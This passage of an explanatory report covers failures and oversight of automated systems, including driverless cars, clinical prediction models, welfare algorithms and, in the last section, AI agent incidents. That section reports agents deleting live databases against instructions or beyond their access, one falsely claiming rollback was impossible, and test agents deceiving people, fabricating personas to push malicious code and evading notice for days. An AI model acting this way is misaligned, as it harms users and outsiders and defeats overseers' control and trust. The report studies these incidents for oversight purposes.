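| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The car's software |
| Remote assistance | A person advises and the software drives |
| Temporary no-entry zone | Local emergency officials |
| Restriction on the fleet | Waymo's Field Safety Committee, or the DMV through the permit |
| Recall | Waymo's Safety Board, with NHTSA able to investigate |

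### Cruise: a fallback that injured someone

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began a minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling the car towards the kerb. This dragged her about 20 feet and did more harm than staying still would have done.

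Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV said that Cruise had also not shown its officials the part of the video with the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to a California State Assembly document, the company lost its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

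The omission mattered because Cruise's other cars ran similar software and could have made the same mistake after another crash. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. Honest crash reports help limit the harm from later crashes because regulators need to know what happened before they can restrict a fleet or demand a better fallback.

### Disengagements: an early measure

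When nearly every test car had a safety driver, the most widely available measure of reliability was the *disengagement*, an exit from autonomous mode. Most disengagements did not involve a crash. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Variation (independent events = 1) |
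|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.0 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.1 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 3.0 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.1 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile. Judging from the figures, it drove about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 and had seven times Waymo's rate. Ranking the companies by raw counts would have put Waymo last and Pony AI first.

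To find out whether each company was improving, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements in month *t* as

$$\text{expected count} = \text{miles driven} \times e^{\alpha + \beta t}$$

where *α* sets the company's starting rate and *β* is its monthly trend. A negative *β* means fewer disengagements per mile. For Waymo, *β* was −0.021, which amounts to a fall of about 40% over two years.

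The simplest version of this model treats disengagements as independent, so the variance of a monthly count equals its average. On that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's trend was 0.011, and the 95% interval for its two-year change ran from a 64% fall to a 1% rise, which would suggest probable progress. However, Waymo's counts came in clusters and had about twice the expected variance. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √2.03, to 0.016, and widens the interval to run from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

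Pony AI's counts were even more clustered, but its rate fell so steeply that the improvement remained clear. Cruise's improvement also remained clear. Zoox's trend was flat, but it had driven too little for this to mean much. Correcting for clustering widens the margin of error but doesn't explain the clusters, which could come from new routes or changes to the fleet.

Disengagement figures are now mainly of historical interest. They depend partly on the safety driver, since a nervous driver intervenes more often and a dangerous manoeuvre isn't counted if the driver doesn't interrupt it. Many test cars also no longer have a driver on board. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and nearly half of them were in driverless testing, according to the State Assembly document.

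### Waymo's crashes over 271 million miles

A raw count of crashes is misleading because driverless car companies report minor contacts that most human drivers would never mention to the police. Among the collisions Waymo reported that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

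By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the company's figures for crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
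| Airbag deployed in any vehicle, all areas | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death, all areas | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. If that human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only about 3 against 58 expected. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for either reduction, and the main uncertainty is in the benchmark.

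Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo's own injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the reduction relative to the benchmark is larger in San Francisco, mostly because the benchmark there is nearly three times as high.

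Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which it assumes are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such correction, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the correction.

Other differences between the benchmark and Waymo's data are harder to remove. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it represents drivers in general rather than careful ones. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts have also noted that the cars covered by the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

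The improvement is also uneven. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of their total. These figures count every injury crash equally, regardless of who was at fault or how severe the injury was.

### Independent checks and insurance claims

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

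The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The results for all police-reportable crashes vary more. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS also had to use mileage data supplied by Waymo, so its check is not fully independent.

Insurance claims are a different kind of check because a claim against Waymo depends partly on who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% against human drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features, so newer cars explain little of the gap. However, claims can take a long time to settle, and they don't cover dangerous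 driving that causes no injury or damage.

A similar comparison isn't possible for any other operator. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. IIHS considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

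### Deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare death rates, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, and Waymo has driven slightly less than that.

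Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructed crashes began with human mistakes, so they can't show how many deaths would come from mistakes that only the software makes, such as those behind Waymo's recalls.

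### School buses: a fix that may not have worked

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the defect to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025 and installed on more than 3,000 driving systems.

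Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB is investigating other incidents from January 2026.

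In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was on the road for about three months before the fix, and the inquiry opened nearly a year after it. If cars met school buses equally often throughout, a fix that halved the incident rate would still leave about two-thirds of the incidents after it. To judge whether the fix helped, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

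### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

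Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June. The update was meant to make cars better at recognising construction zones and slow down in them. Waymo also expanded what remote assistants could do if a car entered one.

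The incursions continued in early November, when three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Effective 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV stressed that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

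Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where they had been available, including Phoenix and Miami. Rides on ordinary streets continued. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to California's freeways.

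On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they apparently cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. It still had no permanent fix on 30 November, so the cars were staying off freeways.

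That recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There had been 13 in April and May. Judging whether the June update helped would also require the number of freeway miles the cars drove or, better, the number of closures they approached.

Keeping the cars off freeways was an effective way to contain the problem, and Waymo had done something similar for floods. According to NHTSA, after a car encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day. Both measures made the service less useful and left the cars no better at handling the hazards, but they gave Waymo time to develop a repair.

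### How a good average can hide a shared fault

A fault can be serious enough to justify taking a fleet off all freeways and still barely change the fleet's average injury-crash rate. Nobody reported an injury in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Even if the comparison had counted all 11 incidents in October and November as injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

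The average also combines many versions of the software. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and the cars drove 5 million miles before Waymo replaced it. The update would cause about three extra crashes among more than 180, and the published reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo doesn't divide its results by software release because smaller samples would make the results less certain.

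Human drivers make many mistakes, but mostly independently. Waymo's cars share software, so if one mishandles a situation, others probably will too, as seven did on one day in May. Duplicate sensors or brakes on each car do little to prevent this kind of common-cause failure across a fleet. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within two weeks, which no one could do with human drivers, but it spread the school-bus defect to thousands of cars.

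The average is still the right figure for estimating how many injuries Waymo's service prevents on city streets, where the evidence is strong, but it doesn't show whether the cars can drive past a road crew at freeway speed. California's order reflects this difference by closing the freeways to Waymo and leaving the city streets open.

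## Medical and public decision systems: unequal errors, appeals and withdrawal

Mistakes in medicine and public administration can be harder to notice than a car crash, because the decision itself can hide the evidence that it was wrong. A patient may never learn that a hospital's software missed an infection, and a family may accept a benefits office's mistaken refusal as correct.

### Outcomes that nobody can check

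If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the trial or reoffended if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example but notes that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from comatose patients whom they expect not to recover. Those patients die whether or not the doctors were right, so a model trained on their deaths partly learns when doctors withdraw treatment. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because treatment was withdrawn or they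 had another fatal complication. Experts had estimated these patients' chances of recovery. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well could give quite different probabilities for this group. The experts' estimates are informed guesses, so they can't establish which model was right, but a test on known outcomes alone would have missed the disagreement.

Treatment can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 50 from deteriorating. Only 10 flagged patients then get worse, so the alerts appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 50%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct for this with

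$$\text{true PPV} = \text{observed PPV} - \frac{CE}{P(\text{alert})}$$

where PPV is the share of alerts that are right and *CE* is the change the model causes in the share of all patients who deteriorate. Here *CE* is −0.04 and one patient in ten gets an alert, so the true PPV is 0.1 + 0.04/0.1 = 0.5. The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and no data can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. Hospitals could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that might harm them.

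Other outcomes arrive late, and for these *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier substitute, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

### Epic's sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs, and patients need treatment quickly. In 2018, the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

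*External validation* means testing a model on patients its developer did not use. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC, which measures how well its scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

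Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's arose because Epic defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

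Results elsewhere varied widely, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in the external tests that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

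Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

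By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

### Unequal errors and drift

Evaluators find unequal errors by comparing error rates between groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but the result depends on what they count as an error. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a tool that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and the inequality appeared only when the researchers compared scores with illness. Removing this inequality would have raised the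 Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found no major differences in the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked cases that the model also missed aren't counted as misses.

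Small groups also make differences hard to detect. The Michigan data included only 45 sepsis cases among Hispanic patients. If the model caught 60% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

A model's accuracy can also *drift* as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. COVID-19 brought an abrupt change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

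The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Still, the number of alerts is a useful early warning because a hospital can count them every day without waiting for outcomes.

### Recalls and reports of harm

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The process doesn't require a prospective trial on patients. One paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

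*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

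A later study gives weaker support for that link. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Accounting for other features, such as whether the product included hardware, removed much of the difference, and what remained could be due to chance.

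Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure because someone first has to notice the problem. The FDA's adverse event database should help with this, but it has large gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices, and over 98% concerned fewer than five devices. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither description indicated that the device was responsible.

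The database also doesn't record how much each device is used, so nobody can calculate failure rates from the reports. A company may have many reports because its device is bad, because the device is widely used, or because its staff are unusually diligent about reporting. The form's only categories are malfunction, injury and death, so drift and unequal errors don't fit.

### Planned updates and clinicians' overrides

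Manufacturers can correct drift by retraining a model, but a significant change normally requires another FDA review. Since a 2022 change in US law, they can submit a *predetermined change control plan*. In it, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

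For example, a plan could allow yearly retraining if the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one without raising more false alarms. This removes a reason to leave an outdated model in place. But the plan protects patients only from failures its tests can detect, and a test that counts only treated sepsis would still miss the unrecognised cases.

Clinicians are another check because they can override the model. With Epic's second version, between one in eight and one in four flagged patients had sepsis, so dismissing an alert will usually be right. Overrides help much less with missed cases, because there is no alert to question. A low override rate, like a high approval rate for an agent's requests, could reflect either accurate alerts or automation bias.

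### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's risk factors was whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had a high score, which made it hard for them to disagree with the score.

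The model only selected cases, and people decided how to treat the families. They often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error or an unpaid contribution. Many victims came to the authority's attention through investigations of childcare agencies, not through the model. Switching the model off would have prevented only part of the harm.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families. Journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law in 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

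Redress has taken longer than that. Officials finished assessing more than 69,000 applications for compensation at the end of 2025, according to a Dutch parliamentary document (Staten-Generaal). By then the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, the government told the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget at nearly €12 billion, with thousands of objections still open. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date, and that each extra year costs about €200 million.

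The compensation scheme also had errors. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for real victims. Generous rules can still be defensible after such a scandal, because strict checks had caused the original harm to families.

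### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. From 2015, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. From 2016, it automated most of this process and left people to disprove any discrepancy.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The person truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the system applied the A$500 average to those fortnights and calculated a debt.

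People began complaining publicly within months of the automation. In March 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn of them. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was conceding a test case in the Federal Court.

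By then, the scheme had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people, and the government had collected about A$751 million of that. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in a first settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

### What appeals can reveal

Robodebt shows that people can win appeals without the organisation correcting the same error for everyone else. Appeal figures are also a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal and the office reverses 80 refusals. At least 80 refusals were wrong, but nobody has reviewed the other 900. If the same proportion of those were wrong, there would be 720 more errors. That estimate would be too high because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but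 some of them are too ill or too poorly informed to do so, which would make it too low.

The office could find out by reviewing a random sample of the 900. If reviewers examined 200 and found 30 wrong, the office would estimate about 135 errors among the 900, for a total of about 215.

Figures from US health insurance are close to this example. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people covered by the federal Medicare programme, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

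These figures cover all refusals, including those in which software played no part, and some reversals may have followed because a doctor supplied a missing document. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers still overturned more than eight in ten of those appealed. If only the strongest cases had reached appeal before, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that insurers would also overturn many of the refusals that nobody appealed if they reviewed them.

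Differences between insurers are harder to interpret. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals and Kaiser reversed 51%, but only 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals led to an appeal.

### Notice, explanation, reconsideration and withdrawal

People need *notice* of a decision in time to contest it, including notice that software contributed. They also need an *explanation* specific enough to dispute. No one could have found the averaging error from a Robodebt letter that stated only the amount owed. *Human reconsideration* means that someone with the authority to change the decision reviews the evidence afresh.

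The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. When it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. The word "solely" could have excluded systems like the Dutch one, in which an official made the final decision. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it added that people must get an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

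The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps people's rights to be informed about such decisions, obtain human intervention and challenge them. The United States has no general equivalent, and rights there depend on the sector. Medicare Advantage members, for example, can have an independent body review a refusal that their insurer upholds.

All these rights depend mainly on individuals coming forward. When the errors are systematic, the remedy is *withdrawal*, which means stopping the system and reopening its past decisions. Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts within weeks because its staff saw the problem and had the authority to act. Benefit recipients cannot stop a system themselves, so public systems may keep running until a court intervenes. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases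 to look for fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect privacy.

### Refusing a use altogether

Some critics oppose deploying certain systems at all, mainly live facial recognition in public places. Suppose cameras compare 100,000 passers-by a day with a police watchlist and falsely match one innocent person in 10,000. That gives ten false matches a day, so if the cameras also find four wanted people, most of the matches are wrong. The errors may also fall unequally. In 2019, tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms had far higher false match rates for some ethnic groups than for others. If a false match leads to someone being held overnight, a later appeal can't undo the detention.

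People make mistakes in these decisions too. Witnesses often misidentify suspects, and mistaken witnesses contributed to most of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Software can do better than people at some public decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm could have cut pretrial detention in New York City by up to 42% without increasing crime. They addressed the selective labels problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, so the researchers could observe how those defendants behaved.

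This is a good reason to compare a system with the people who would otherwise decide, and for bail the comparison may favour the software. It is a weaker defence of live facial recognition, because part of the objection to that technology doesn't depend on errors. A perfectly accurate system would let the police identify everyone at a protest, which officers and witnesses could not do. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this objection. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

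## Language-model services and agents: what incident reports show

A company that runs a language model can log every request and every action an agent takes, so failures should be easier to reconstruct than a wrong decision to refuse someone a benefit. But the logs are usually private, so outsiders mostly learn about an *incident* (a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm) from someone involved in it.

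### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. The table gives examples of each.

| Level | What goes wrong | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Component | The model, its data or its servers produce a wrong or unsupported output | Source checks, monitoring for drift |
| 2. Operating loop | The agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check, keeps retrying or asks for help too late | Validation, rollback |
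| 3. Agent conduct | The agent's actions violate authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety | Least privilege, approval by separate software, off switches |
| 4. Network or governance | Agents amplify each other's errors, or people oversee them poorly | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

Level 2 concerns whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and level 3 concerns whether its actions were allowed. An agent could check everything carefully and then do something forbidden. A serious incident often involves several levels, so the scheme is more useful for finding things to fix than for counting failures by type.

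### A chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known case of a system failing by giving wrong information rather than by taking a wrong action. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot, which could only give information, replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

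Moffatt claimed the discount after flying, and Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading. A year later, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, so the link to the correct policy was a poor safeguard.

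Pan and colleagues class the Air Canada chatbot case as mainly a component failure. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case is weak evidence about language models in particular. It does show that a wrong answer can cost someone money even when the system takes no action.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. The agent could change the code and the live database. Lemkin told it to make no more changes without permission, but no software enforced that instruction, and the agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

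Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The deletion was a conduct failure because Lemkin had forbidden it. The false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion if he had believed it.

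The second deletion happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. An agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. It deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Other outlets give 25 April, but that is the day the founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon".

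TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes three missing safeguards. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and the agent had access to credentials that worked outside the staging environment. Storing the backups with the data made a common-cause failure almost certain, because anything that destroyed the volume would destroy both.

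Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the business was in disarray for about 30 hours. Staff rebuilt what they could by hand. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Railway also extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which gives people time to notice mistakes like this one, which took nine seconds.

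The agent's conduct was again part of the problem, since it acted outside its working environment. The operating loop also failed, because nothing checked an irreversible command before it ran.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in a cyber test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

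AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

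The actions began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

Harm was avoided mostly because other people were cautious. The volunteer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

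AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. Most testing could then resume, about two months after the incident.

At least one trade article wrongly counted the PocketOS deletion among the 19 actions. All 19 happened in AISI's own tests in late July, three months after PocketOS lost its data.

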